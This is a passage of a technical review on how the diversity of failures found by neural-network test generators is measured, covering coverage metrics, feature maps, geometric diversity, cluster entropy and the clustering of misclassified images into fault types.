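# Diversity and Clustering of the Failures Found by Neural Network Test Generators

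## Failures, faults and failure regions

A test generator for a neural network is a program that creates new inputs to make the network fail. Engineers use generators because they can keep producing new cases, whereas a fixed test set contains only those already collected. The result is a list of failing inputs, often very long, but its length does not show how many different weaknesses caused the failures.

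Suppose two generators each report 1,000 images that a handwritten-digit network misreads. The first list consists of variants of one slanted 7, all read as a 1. The second covers dozens of confusions, such as 4s read as 9s and thin 8s read as 3s. An engineer repairing the network might fix the first set of failures by adding slanted 7s to the training data. The failures in the second list would take far more work to fix and may point to a problem with the training as a whole. Someone judging whether the network is safe enough to read the amounts on cheques has to be more careful with the first list, because the network may have only that one weakness, or it may have dozens of which the generator found one.

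### From seed to failure

Most generators start from a seed, an existing input that the network handles correctly. Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, describe one such generator, DeepJanus. For digits, they took seeds from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. DeepJanus converts a seed into smooth curves, shifts one of the points that control the curves by a small random amount, and turns the curves back into an image for the network.

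The generator then needs a rule, called the oracle, for deciding whether the network's answer is wrong. In the digit experiment, the rule is that a slightly altered 5 is still a 5, so any other answer counts as a failure. Finally, the generator uses a score to decide whether to keep the altered digit, and it continues altering the ones it keeps. Generators differ most in how they change the seed. DLFuzz, an older tool, alters the pixels directly, and its images look like blurred, noisy copies of the original.

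A failure is an input on which the network's output is wrong according to the oracle, so the oracle's mistakes can make the failure count wrong. Riccio and Tonella showed people 90 failing images that DeepJanus had generated for a well-trained digit classifier. People recognised the original digit in 69 of them and saw a different digit in the other 21. For a poorly trained classifier, they recognised the original in 82 of 90. Only one person looked at each image, so these figures are rough, but up to a quarter of the well-trained network's failures may be images that no longer show the original digit. When there is no seed image whose label carries over, people have to label every image. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), whose method *DeepGD* chooses which images to label, point out that this can take several experts.

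### Why a network's faults are hard to name

Software engineers have settled terms for ordinary programs, summarised in *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020). A developer makes a mistake, which puts a fault into the code, and the fault may cause a failure when the program runs that code. *Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Leung and Mak, 2004) gives a small example. A program takes two numbers x and y between 0 and 10, and its condition x + y > 3 should be x + y > 4. Every input whose sum is above 3 but no higher than 4 takes the wrong branch. These inputs fill 3.5% of the input square, but they all fail because of one fault. The wrong character is easy to identify, and correcting it removes all the failures.

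The number of failures can far exceed the number of faults. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) reports an experiment with two fuzzers, programs that feed altered inputs to software until it crashes. After automatic filtering for duplicates, the researchers had 57,142 inputs that crashed a small utility called cxxfilt. They built 812 versions of the utility from its later history and ran every input on each version. If an input stopped causing a crash after a correction, they assigned it to the fault that the correction removed. Nearly all the inputs traced back to nine faults, and a single fault accounted for 31,103 of them. One fuzzer produced significantly more crashes than the other but found only slightly more faults, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Fuzzing research still distinguishes failures from faults. *Robustness-Aware Evaluation and Enhancement of Mutation-Based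 Fuzzing for Bug Discovery* (2026), for example, counts distinct error signatures because "many inputs trigger one defect".

This way of identifying faults depends on having corrections to apply one at a time. A trained network has no faulty line to correct, because its behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers set by a training algorithm. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) and *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) both note that a wrong classification need not indicate a bug at all, since nobody can guarantee that such a model is right every time. Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, question whether a network can properly be said to contain a fault, since its errors emerge from training rather than from a programmer's mistake, and its developers expect some of them. They use the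 word "fault" for convenience and leave the question open. They also observe that retraining may fail to remove the error and may damage behaviour that was correct before. If an input stops failing after retraining, almost any of the changed weights could be responsible, so the test that worked for cxxfilt has no direct equivalent for networks.

Networks can have faults in the developer's sense. Riccio and Tonella produced their poor digit reader by changing one training setting, the learning rate, which controls how far each correction moves the weights. Accuracy on the test images fell from 99.11% to 84.34%. A developer would call that one fault, although grouping the misread digits by appearance would presumably yield many groups. Research on failure diversity mostly uses "fault" in a narrower sense, to mean a weakness of the trained network that causes a group of similar failures. In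 *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) group misread images that resemble each other and go wrong in similar ways, and they explicitly assume that each group has its own cause. Faults of this kind are estimates, and the section on clustering discusses how reliable they are.

### Why failing inputs might lie together

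The assumption that similar failures share a cause has a precedent in the testing of ordinary programs. Chan and colleagues (1996) sorted the layouts of failing inputs into three patterns:

- In a block pattern, the failures fill one or a few compact areas of the input space.
- In a strip pattern, they form a narrow band, as in the x + y example.
- In a point pattern, they are single inputs or tiny areas scattered over the whole space.

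In the lecture slides *Adaptive Random Testing*, Wong (2012) gives an example of a point pattern, in which a program computes the wrong function only when x and y are both multiples of 10. These inputs make up one in a hundred pairs of whole numbers and form a regular grid. Grouping the failures by nearness would make this single fault look like many.

Such cases seem to be less common. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019) gathers the evidence, including a study by Bishop in which the large majority of detected faults caused contiguous failure regions with sharp edges, and work by White and Cohen that found the same for errors in a program's conditions. This is a tendency observed in particular programs, so *Invariant-Driven Automated Testing* (2026) overstates it in calling contiguous regions "proven".

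Adaptive random testing uses this tendency to choose tests. If failing inputs lie together, passing inputs do too, so the neighbours of an input that has passed are poor candidates for the next test. In the version that Chen, Leung and Mak tried, the first test is a random input. If it passes, the method draws ten random candidates, measures the distance from each to the nearest input already run, and runs the candidate with the greatest distance. It repeats this step until a test fails.

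On all twelve small numerical programs with planted errors, this took fewer tests on average than random choice. The reduction ranged from 52% down to about 1%, and for two programs it was too small to distinguish from chance. Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2015), in *A Revisit of Three Studies Related to Random Testing*, report a proof that a tester who knows the size, shape and orientation of the failure regions, but nothing about their location, can at best halve the number of tests that random choice needs to reach a first failure.

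Adaptive random testing aims to find the first failure, after which the developer stops and repairs the program, whereas a test generator for neural networks may collect hundreds of failures before anyone looks at them. The network generator also tends to have some information about where failures lie, because it starts from a chosen seed and can see how confident the network is in its answer. This information speeds up the search but can also lead it back to the same place repeatedly.

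### Failure regions and the frontier

A failure region is a connected part of the input space in which inputs fail. *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) traces such a region outward from one failing input. The method takes steps in a chosen direction until a test passes, turns back with a step half as long, and continues until it is close to the edge. Repeating this in several directions outlines the region. One version uses 2d + 2^d directions for an input with d numbers, or eight directions for two numbers. An MNIST image has 784 pixel values, so this version would need more than 2^784 directions, which no computer could try.

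Riccio and Tonella also look for the edge of failure regions, but they sample it instead of outlining each region. Their frontier of behaviours is a set of pairs of similar inputs, where the network is correct on one input and fails on the other. For each image, their tool DeepJanus computes a margin, which is the network's confidence in the right digit minus its highest confidence in any other digit. The margin is positive when the network classifies the image correctly and negative when it does not, so the product of a pair's two margins is negative exactly when the pair straddles the frontier. A second score rewards pairs that are far from those already in the archive and penalises distance between the two members of a pair. They added the reward for distance from the archive after preliminary runs without it got stuck and covered only a tiny part of the frontier.

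The DeepJanus paper also compares DeepJanus with DLFuzz on the same seeds. For the well-trained digit reader, the failures from DeepJanus lay on average 10.6 units of pixel distance from a standard printed digit, against 9.9 for DLFuzz, and the paper takes this as evidence that DeepJanus explores the frontier more thoroughly. However, an average distance from one reference image measures how far out the failures lie, and it would be just as high for a tight cluster of failures far from the reference. The number of pairs in the archive is no better as a measure of spread, because it depends on a distance threshold that the tester chooses. Any new pair within that threshold of a stored pair must compete with it for one place.

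### Activations, embeddings and clusters

Describing failures as near or far apart requires a distance measure, and pixel differences often make a poor one. Moving a 7 two pixels to the left changes many pixel values but leaves the digit looking the same. Researchers therefore tend to compare inputs using other numerical representations.

Such numbers can come from inside a network. A neural network consists of layers of small computing units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function to produce its activation. The activations of one layer form a list that records how that layer responded to an image. Later layers generally respond to larger features, such as whole shapes. If two failing images have similar activations in a late layer, the network has processed them similarly, even if they look different to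 a person. Comparing failures this way requires access to the inside of the network under test, which an outside supplier may not grant.

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an input, with similar inputs lying close together. The activations of a trained network other than the one under test can serve as an embedding. Aghababaeyan and colleagues (2021) pass each image through VGG-16, an image classifier trained on a large collection of labelled photographs. They record the activations just after the last layer that scans the image for local patterns, and rescale each number to lie between 0 and 1. This embedding is computed without the network under test, so it describes the image but contains no information about why that network misclassified it. VGG-16 was also trained on photographs, so two digits that lie close together in its activations may be quite different inputs for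 a digit classifier.

Clustering sorts items into groups by the distances between them, without labels that define the groups. The analyst chooses the distance measure and, directly or through a setting, the number of groups. An, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Test Distance for Failure Clustering with Hypergraph Modelling*, use three failing tests of a small program to show how the choice of distance can mislead. One test fails because of one faulty component, and the other two fail because of another. If the analyst measures distance as the share of components on which two runs differ, the two tests with the same fault are 0.50 apart, but one of them is only 0.33 from the unrelated test, so the algorithm would join the wrong pair. A distance that accounts for how suspicious each component looks puts the right pair together.

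An and colleagues consider a clustering good if all failures in a group share a cause (homogeneity) and all failures with the same cause are in one group (completeness). Their tool met both conditions in 418 of 605 test runs on programs with several known faults. They could check this because they knew the faults in advance. For a trained network, there is usually no list of known faults to check the clusters against.

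### Layout, reach and grouping

The thousand slanted 7s therefore raise three separate questions. The first is how failures are distributed in the input space, which depends on the network and the oracle. The network may fail on slanted 7s and little else. The second is which failures the generator reaches. There may be dozens of failure regions, with the generator confined to one because all its seeds were 7s or because its score did not reward moving away from failures it had already found. The third is how an analyst groups the failures found. The thousand images may come from several weaknesses, say one on thin strokes and one on thick, which an embedding insensitive to stroke width would merge into a single cluster. A published number of clusters depends on all three, so two studies of the same network could report three clusters and thirty without either having made a mistake.

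## How the diversity of a set of failures is measured

A diversity measure scores how much the failures in a set differ from one another. Testers often compare generators by the number of failures each one finds, but *CAFD* (2026), a paper on detecting faults in image classifiers, calls such comparisons "highly misleading" because many inputs may fail for the same reason. A diversity measure can be based on the network's wrong answers, input features that a person can name, an embedding, activations inside the network, or clusters. The same failures can score high on one measure and low on another, so the choice of measure can affect which of two generators looks better.

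### Distinct wrong answers

For a classifier, the measure that needs the least computation is the number of different wrong classes it outputs. *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (Duan, Che and Yang, 2026) uses this count to evaluate BayesWarp, a generator that makes 10,000 altered versions of each seed image. If the classifier labels altered versions of a 5 as 3, 6 and 8, the seed scores three, whether ten versions fail or several thousand.

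With K classes, this score cannot exceed K − 1. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the maximum is nine. BayesWarp scored around eight or nine, so a better generator could hardly score higher. BayesWarp's design also helps it score well on this measure, because its search targets the wrong classes one after another and spends a fixed number of alterations on each. The high score shows that the search reaches the classes it targets, but it is weaker evidence that the network has eight or nine separate weaknesses around each seed.

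Other studies count pairs of classes. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) defines a misclassified image's fault type as the pair of its true class and its predicted class, so a 7 classified as a 1 has the type 7 → 1. With K classes there are K(K − 1) possible types, which is 90 for the ten digits and 9,900 for a hundred classes.

Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, count a different kind of pair for their generator LATTE. They give each input to two networks and record the two predicted classes whenever they differ. Order does not matter, so ten classes allow only 45 pairs. If one network predicts 4 and the other 9, either or both may be wrong, so a count of these pairs is not comparable with a count of pairs of true and predicted classes.

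With many classes, the number of failures limits how many types of error can be found more than the number of possible pairs does. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) describes a method for choosing which test images to examine first. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the method selected 5% of the test images, or 500. These revealed 374 distinct types of error, against 360 for the strongest competing method. Five hundred images can show at most 500 types, so neither method could approach the 9,900 possible pairs. The new method also tends to rank failures earlier, so its lead of 14 may come from finding more failures rather than more varied ones.

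None of these counts reflects what the inputs look like. If a network misclassifies thin 8s and thick 8s as 3s for unrelated reasons, the pair count is one, although the network has two weaknesses. The count can also be too high. A network that fails on faint images may misclassify faint examples of every digit, so one weakness could produce dozens of pairs.

### Feature maps and distances between inputs

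A feature map describes failures by properties that an engineer can recognise. *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) builds such maps for handwritten digits. It measures two properties of each image, such as stroke boldness and discontinuity (how broken up the line is), and places the image on a grid of up to 25 by 25 cells by their values. Its main measure of failure diversity is the number of cells that contain at least one failure, so a thousand failures with the same boldness and discontinuity count only once.

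They also measure how far apart the cells with failures lie, using a score they call misbehaviour sparseness:

MS = (1 / |M|) · Σᵢ maxⱼ d(i, j)

Here M is the set of cells with failures, i and j are cells in M, and d(i, j) is the number of horizontal and vertical steps between them. The formula takes the distance from each cell in M to the farthest other cell in M and averages these distances. Failures that cover more of the grid can therefore score lower. On a 25-by-25 grid, two failures in opposite corners score 48, the highest possible value, while failures in all 625 cells score only about 36.5, because cells near the middle have shorter maximum distances (24 steps for the middle cell). The sparseness score is therefore of little use without the number of cells with failures.

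The number of cells depends on where the grid begins and ends. Zohdinasab and colleagues set the ends of each axis to the smallest and largest values that appeared in any run of any tool. A few extreme images from one tool would make every cell wider, so another tool's failures might fall into fewer cells.

A feature map depends on accurate measurements, so Zohdinasab and colleagues checked theirs against human ratings, which few studies of diversity do. Three of them rated images of digits by eye on five-step scales. In a pilot with 30 images, two of them rated each image, and they counted as agreeing if their ratings were no more than one step apart. Each rater then scored another 200 images alone. For each feature, the team kept the candidate formula whose values correlated best with the ratings.

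| Feature | Best formula | Agreement between raters | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuity | total distance between consecutive sections of the digit | 100% | 0.90 |
| Boldness | number of light pixels | 100% | 0.67 |
| Rotation | slope of a line fitted through the digit's pixels | not measured | 0.43 |
| Smoothness | average angle of the curves | 66% | 0.05 |

DeepHyperion dropped smoothness because people disagreed about it and no formula captured it. It kept rotation, although the formula's correlation of 0.43 with people's ratings leaves more than 80% of the variation in those ratings unexplained. DeepHyperion had its largest lead on the map of rotation against boldness, with over 250 more failing cells than the next tool. Some of those cells may differ in a number that only loosely matches what a person would call rotation. The raters had also designed the tool,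 so ratings from outsiders would have been a stronger test.

For simulated roads, the same procedure gave correlations between 0.58 and 0.66 for smoothness, complexity and the range of directions a road takes. The team did not compare its two measures of driving behaviour, one of which is the variation in steering angle, with human ratings.

All this takes time and domain knowledge. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) excludes DeepHyperion from its comparison because the researchers had no ready-made features for their complex environments and lacked the expertise to design them.

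Diversity can also be measured without a grid, using the distances between inputs. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025), which concerns the testing of agents that learn by trial and error, describes each test scenario by a list of numbers. One of its measures is the mean straight-line distance from a new scenario to those already selected. This mean can be the same for a duplicate as for a test that differs from all the earlier ones. If the earlier tests lie at 0 and 10 on a line, a new test at 10 repeats one of them but has a mean distance of 5, as does a new test at 5. Adaptive random testing uses the distance to the nearest earlier test, which is 0 for the duplicate and 5 for the test in the middle.

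Coverage Inverted Distance measures how much of a failure region the tests have missed, which neither of the other two distances does. It works only when researchers know the whole region in advance, as in the studies described in the section on exhaustive testing.

### Volume, variance and compression

Geometric diversity needs no named features. Aghababaeyan and colleagues compute it from the VGG-16 embedding, which turns each image into 512 numbers. They put these numbers into a matrix V with one row for each image in the set S, and calculate

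G(S) = det(V Vᵀ)

Each row of V is a vector in a space with 512 dimensions. The determinant is the squared volume of the slanted box that has these vectors as its edges. For two vectors of length 1 with an angle θ between them, the score is 1 − cos²θ, which is 1 at 90 degrees, about 0.03 at 10 degrees, and 0 when the vectors are identical.

The score depends on the lengths of the arrows as well as the angle between them. Two arrows of length 2 that are 30 degrees apart score 4, more than two arrows of length 1 at a right angle. A set of images can therefore score higher just because its feature values are larger. Rescaling every feature to lie between 0 and 1, as Aghababaeyan and colleagues do, limits this effect but does not remove it.

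A single exact duplicate gives the box zero volume. Ninety-nine very different images and one copy therefore score 0, the same as a hundred copies of one image, so duplicates must be removed before the score is calculated. This still leaves near-duplicates, which are common among failures because a generator may alter the same seed many times. A single pair of nearly identical images pulls the score of the whole set towards zero.

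The size of the set is also limited. A space with 512 dimensions has at most 512 independent directions, so any set of more than 512 images scores 0, however varied it is. For larger sets, Aghababaeyan and colleagues suggest taking the numbers from the deepest layer that still supplies enough independent features. Scores should also be compared only between sets of the same size, because each image adds a dimension to the box, and the volume of a 50-dimensional box can't be meaningfully compared with that of a 100-dimensional one.

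The standard deviation is a simpler measure of spread in the same embedding. The analyst computes the standard deviation of each feature across the set, giving σ₁ to σₘ for m features, and combines them into one number:

STD(S) = √(σ₁² + … + σₘ²)

A diversity score based on standard deviation can be higher for two tight groups than for an evenly spread set. With one feature, the values 0, 0, 10 and 10 have a standard deviation of 5, while 0, 3.3, 6.7 and 10 have one of about 3.7. This is a serious flaw for measuring failures, because two groups of near-copies could score higher than many different failures.

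Normalized compression distance is based on the idea that similar things compress well together. If a file contains a hundred nearly identical images, a compression program can store the first and then little more than the differences. Writing C(S) for the compressed size of a set, the calculation begins with

NCD₁(S) = (C(S) − min C(s)) / max C(S \ {s})

The numerator of NCD₁ is the compressed size of the whole set minus the smallest compressed size of any single member. The denominator is the largest compressed size the set can have after one member is removed. The final score is the highest NCD₁ of the set or any of its subsets. It lies between 0 and 1, and a higher score should mean more variety.

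Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested the three measures on sets whose variety they controlled. They began with 20 sets of 100 images, each set from a single class. They then replaced half the images in each set with images from a second class and scored the sets again. They continued adding classes in equal shares until each set contained all ten.

Geometric diversity rose with every added class on every dataset tested. Standard deviation mostly rose, but dipped slightly at seven classes on MNIST and between nine and ten on CIFAR-10. Normalized compression distance did not rise consistently. Its averages stayed between 0.9895 and 0.9913, and scoring a set of 100 images took about an hour. Using raw MNIST images instead of the embedding gave similarly poor results. The researchers dropped the measure, but think a better match between image format and compression program might make it work.

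The check shows that geometric diversity changes with the mix of classes in a set of ordinary test images. The experiment did not test variation within a class, which also occurs among failures. For example, a hundred thin, slanted 7s and a hundred 7s with every kind of stroke and slant each contain only one class. It is not yet known whether the score distinguishes these two sets.

### Activations inside the network

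Coverage measures describe a set of inputs by how the network's neurons respond to it. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one input in the set. Aghababaeyan and colleagues cite studies in which a few inputs reached 100% coverage, after which adding more varied inputs cannot raise the score. The measure also pools activations across the whole set, so one strange image that activates 80% of the neurons scores higher than a hundred varied failures that together activate 70%.

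Several refinements make the ceiling harder to reach:

- K-multisection coverage divides the range of activations that each neuron showed in training into k bands, and counts the bands that the inputs reach.
- Neuron boundary coverage counts cases in which a neuron's activation falls outside its training range.
- Top-k coverage counts the neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one input.
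- Critical neuron coverage considers only the neurons with the most influence on the predicted class. For BayesWarp, Duan and colleagues use the top 10% in each layer.

The scores depend on these settings. In the BayesWarp experiments, k for top-k coverage was 3 on MNIST, 5 on CIFAR-10 and 30 on ImageNet, so the percentages are hard to compare across datasets.

Surprise coverage is based on how unusual an input's activations are compared with those of the training images. One version estimates how likely the activations would have been during training, and another uses the distance to the nearest training activations. The tester divides the range of surprise values into bands and reports the share of bands that contain at least one failure from the set. Because this reduces each failure to one number, two unrelated failures that are equally unusual fall into the same band.

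Aghababaeyan and colleagues also examined whether activation coverage and geometric diversity rise together. They drew 60 random sets of test images for each combination of network and set size, and calculated the correlation between the two scores across the sets. Only 13 of the 175 correlations were positive and statistically significant, where chance alone would produce about four. The two scores therefore seem to measure largely different things, at least on ordinary test images. The section on statistical studies covers which of them is more closely related to faults.

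Most of these measures are quick to compute. For sets of 400 digits, the times ranged from 0.4 to 49 seconds. Geometric diversity was three to five times faster than surprise coverage, while k-multisection and boundary coverage took about 25 times as long as the other measures on one of the larger networks. A bigger obstacle than computing time is that some measures require access to the network's training data as well as its activations.

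An analyst can also compare two failures by measuring the distance between the activations they produce in one layer. This preserves differences that a coverage percentage discards, but the result depends on which layer is chosen, since early layers respond to smaller details than late ones.

Failures can also be compared by their relevance heatmaps, which score each part of an image by its influence on the network's answer. Layer-wise relevance propagation produces a heatmap by passing relevance scores backwards through the network, layer by layer, while keeping their total constant. If two failures have similar heatmaps, the network relied on the same part of both images, so the failures may have a shared cause. Comparing heatmaps pixel by pixel has the same weakness as comparing images that way.

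### Cluster coverage and normalized entropy

Cluster measures sort the failures into groups (the next section explains how) and then describe how each generator's failures are spread across them. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (2023) gives two such measures for agents that learn to park a car, keep a two-legged robot upright or drive along a track. Both start by pooling the failures from all the competing generators.

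If the pool contains k clusters and a generator has at least one failure in c of them, its cluster coverage is

C = c / k

Normalized entropy describes how evenly the failures are spread. If pᵢ is the share of the generator's failures that lie in cluster i, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / log₂ k

An empty cluster adds nothing to the sum. The score is 0 when all the failures lie in one cluster and 1 when every cluster has the same number. Suppose three generators each find 100 failures, and the pool has five clusters:

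| Generator | Failures in each cluster | Cluster coverage | Normalized entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 0.14 |
| B | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 50, 50, 0, 0, 0 | 0.4 | 0.43 |

B does best on both measures. A has higher coverage than C but lower entropy. An engineer who wants a list of weaknesses would probably prefer A, since C missed three clusters. However, four of A's clusters contain only one failure each, and a slightly different clustering might put those failures in other clusters.

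Entropy can also rise when failures are removed. Deleting 95 of the 96 failures in A's largest cluster raises A's entropy from 0.14 to 1.0, although A has found nothing new. Entropy measures how repetitive a list of failures is, which matters to a person who has to read the list, but it does not measure how many weaknesses the generator reached.

The scores also depend on what the analyst clusters. In the driving task of the 2023 paper, a version of the generator Indago that uses a genetic algorithm found 42 failing tracks on average. These failures had a normalized entropy of 97.61% when the researchers clustered the shapes of the tracks, but only 12.73% when they clustered the paths that the car drove. Many different tracks had apparently made the car fail in much the same way. A second version of Indago, which improves one track in small steps, found only 11 failures. It scored 83.80%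 for the tracks and 86.69% for the paths, so its failures were less diverse than the first version's by input but far more diverse by behaviour.

Even the figure of 97.61% may be based on only a few clusters. The researchers accepted a larger number of clusters only if a standard quality score rose at least 20% above the best value so far, which favours small numbers. Most of the average coverages for driving are multiples of 5%, as ten runs with only two clusters would tend to produce. With two clusters, an entropy near 100% would mean only that about half the tracks fell into each.

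When there are few clusters, a few inputs are enough to cover them all. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026), a critique of an activation-based coverage measure, reports an experiment on ordinary test inputs in which the researchers clustered a test set and took one input from each cluster. These 40 inputs scored the same as the full test set on the cluster measure of diversity, although the full set also contains the variation within each cluster.

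Coverage depends on which generators are compared, because the pool contains only the failures that those generators found. A generator that reaches four of five clusters scores 0.8. If another generator is added and finds five more clusters, the first generator's score falls to 0.4 even though its failures have not changed. Coverage figures from two papers that compare different generators are therefore not comparable.

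### Why more failures bring more clusters

A generator that finds more failures tends to cover more clusters, even if its search is no more varied. Suppose that for two generators, each failure has a 96% chance of falling into one cluster and a 1% chance of falling into each of four others. One generator stops after 10 failures and the other after 1,000. The shorter run covers 1.4 of the five clusters on average, a coverage of 0.28, while the longer run almost always covers all five.

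Normalized entropy has a similar bias when failures are few. A single failure always scores 0. Three failures, each in a different one of five clusters, score only 0.68, although three failures cannot cover more than three clusters.

Published failure counts often differ greatly between methods. In the 2023 study of learning agents, the methods averaged between 0 and 42 failures, and the researchers computed coverage and entropy from all the failures each method found. On MNIST, DeepHyperion produced about 7,292 failures per run with its map of rotation against boldness, compared with 43 for DeepJanus and 111 for DLFuzz. DeepJanus could therefore have filled at most 43 cells on average, however varied its failures were. Zohdinasab and colleagues take the larger totals as confirmation that the size of the grid did not bias their results. It is unclear from the totals how much of DeepHyperion's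 lead in filled cells would remain if each tool contributed 43 failures.

Removing duplicates makes the number of failures a slightly better measure of diversity. *DreamTest* (2026), which tests agents that learn by trial and error, excludes exact replays of known failures from its count and separately checks whether the remaining failures are only small variations on the same behaviour. A stricter filter also removes near-copies, but the tester then has to decide how similar two failures must be to count as duplicates.

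Drawing samples of equal size deals with the problem more directly. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, pool the failures of all the methods and cluster them once. They then draw N failures at random, without replacement, from each method's failures, where N is the number found by the method with the fewest. They compute coverage and normalized entropy for each sample, repeat the draw 20 times and report the averages.

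Duan and colleagues apply the same correction to pairs of disagreeing answers when they evaluate LATTE. On MNIST, LATTE found 2,756 failures and the least productive of their three generators found 264, so without the correction LATTE would have had about ten times as many chances to find a new pair. LATTE still had the most distinct pairs after they equalised the sample sizes.

The sample size N can change the ranking. With samples of 10 from the three generators in the table above, the average coverage is about 0.28 for A, 0.90 for B and 0.40 for C. A comes last because most samples miss all four of its clusters that contain only one failure, and it overtakes C only once the sample exceeds 25. Since the method that finds the fewest failures sets N, adding a method that finds very few can reverse the order of two better ones. If it finds only one failure, every method covers exactly one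 cluster and they can't be ranked.

Equal-sized samples show only how varied a fixed number of a generator's failures is likely to be. This is useful to someone who can inspect only that many, but an engineer with a day of computing time may care more about how many clusters the whole run reached. A generator that reaches more clusters because it finds failures faster has an advantage for that engineer, which equal-sized samples remove.

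## Clustering failures into fault types, and tests of whether the clusters are faults

Cluster coverage and normalized entropy are both computed from clusters that an analyst has already made. If the clustering splits one weakness of the network into several clusters, or merges several weaknesses into one cluster, the scores reflect the clustering more than the network. Researchers have tested whether the failures in a cluster share a cause mainly by retraining the network on part of the cluster, or by clustering failures whose causes they had planted.

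### From misclassified images to clusters

Aghababaeyan and colleagues first run a trained image classifier on its training and test sets and collect every image it misclassifies. They describe each image with the 512 VGG-16 numbers they also use for geometric diversity, plus two for the true and predicted classes. Without these two, similar photographs of cats would have nearly the same description even if the classifier labeled one a dog and the other a frog.

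Points in a 514-dimensional space are so sparse that a clustering algorithm has trouble finding the boundaries between groups. The researchers therefore reduce the number of dimensions with UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection). UMAP links each point to its near neighbours and weights each link by the probability that the two points are connected. It then places the points in a space with few dimensions and moves them until the links there resemble the original ones.

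The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, finds dense areas separated by sparse ones. It extends a simpler algorithm, DBSCAN, which draws a circle of fixed radius around every point. A point with enough neighbours inside its circle is a core point. Core points that lie in one another's circles form a cluster, together with any other points in those circles, and all remaining points count as noise. HDBSCAN tries a range of radii and keeps the clusters that last longest without splitting as the radius shrinks. The analyst influences the number of clusters indirectly, by setting the minimum cluster size and how tightly UMAP may pack the points.

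Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried more than 500 combinations of settings for each pair of dataset and network. They compared the results with two scores, both of which run from −1 to 1. The Silhouette score of a point depends on its average distance a to the rest of its own cluster and its average distance b to the nearest other cluster:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means the point is well inside a compact cluster, a score near 0 means it is on the border between two clusters, and a negative score suggests it belongs in the other one. The second score, Density-Based Clustering Validation (DBCV), compares the density inside clusters with the density between them, which suits clusters of irregular shape. The researchers had too many images to inspect one by one, so they also plotted the feature values of each cluster, with one row per image, and found that the rows had a common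 pattern in most clusters.

The settings they chose gave between 85 and 187 clusters:

| Images | Network | Failures in training set | Failures in test set | Silhouette | DBCV | Unclustered test failures | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | LeNet-5 | 8,055 | 1,215 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 58 | 85 |
| MNIST | LeNet-1 | 9,754 | 1,542 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 72 | 137 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | LeNet-4 | 5,636 | 1,157 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 101 | 141 |
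| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 12-layer ConvNet | 1,173 | 1,707 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 56 | 187 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet20 | 2,191 | 1,384 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 78 | 177 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | LeNet-5 | 151 | 3,009 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 213 | 147 |

A network with more failures does not necessarily have more clusters. LeNet-5 misclassified 9,270 MNIST digits, which formed 85 clusters averaging about 109 digits each, whereas the ConvNet misclassified 2,880 photographs, which formed clusters averaging about 15. LeNet-1, which also classifies MNIST digits, has 137 clusters. It may have more weaknesses than LeNet-5, but the researchers also tuned the settings separately for each network, which alone could explain the difference.

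The two scores and the plots do not test whether the failures in a cluster share a cause. They show that the images in a cluster have similar features, which is why the algorithm grouped them. UMAP may also create some of the density that HDBSCAN then detects. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* that UMAP draws points towards their closest neighbours and does not preserve the density of the data. Somewhat reassuringly, they also found that clusters for a network that classifies head poses had similar Silhouette scores in the original space and in UMAP's two dimensions.

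### Clustering by what the network relied on

HUDD (Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs), which Attaoui and colleagues developed earlier, uses relevance heatmaps of the tested network's internal neurons instead of VGG-16 features. If two images fail for the same reason, the same neurons should have influenced both wrong answers.

HUDD applies layer-wise relevance propagation to every failing image, which gives one heatmap per layer, and rescales the values so that layers are comparable. Within a layer, it measures the straight-line distance between each pair of heatmaps and repeatedly merges the closest images into larger groups. It stops where having more clusters would not make them much tighter. HUDD repeats this for all layers and keeps the clusters from the layer where they are tightest.

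SAFE (Safety Analysis based on Feature Extraction), from the same group, doesn't need access to the internals of the network under test. It extracts features with VGG-16, uses principal component analysis to reduce them to the 100 directions in which they vary most, and clusters the result with DBSCAN.

With either method, an engineer looks at a few images from each cluster and decides what they have in common. For a network that detects whether a car seat is occupied, one cluster might contain images of child seats with a bag in them. The engineer could then retrain the network on more images of child seats containing objects or, if that failed, add a radar sensor to the car. A cluster is useful here if it reveals a real weakness, even if other clusters reveal the same one. To count faults, however, each weakness should have exactly one cluster.

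### Retraining on part of a cluster

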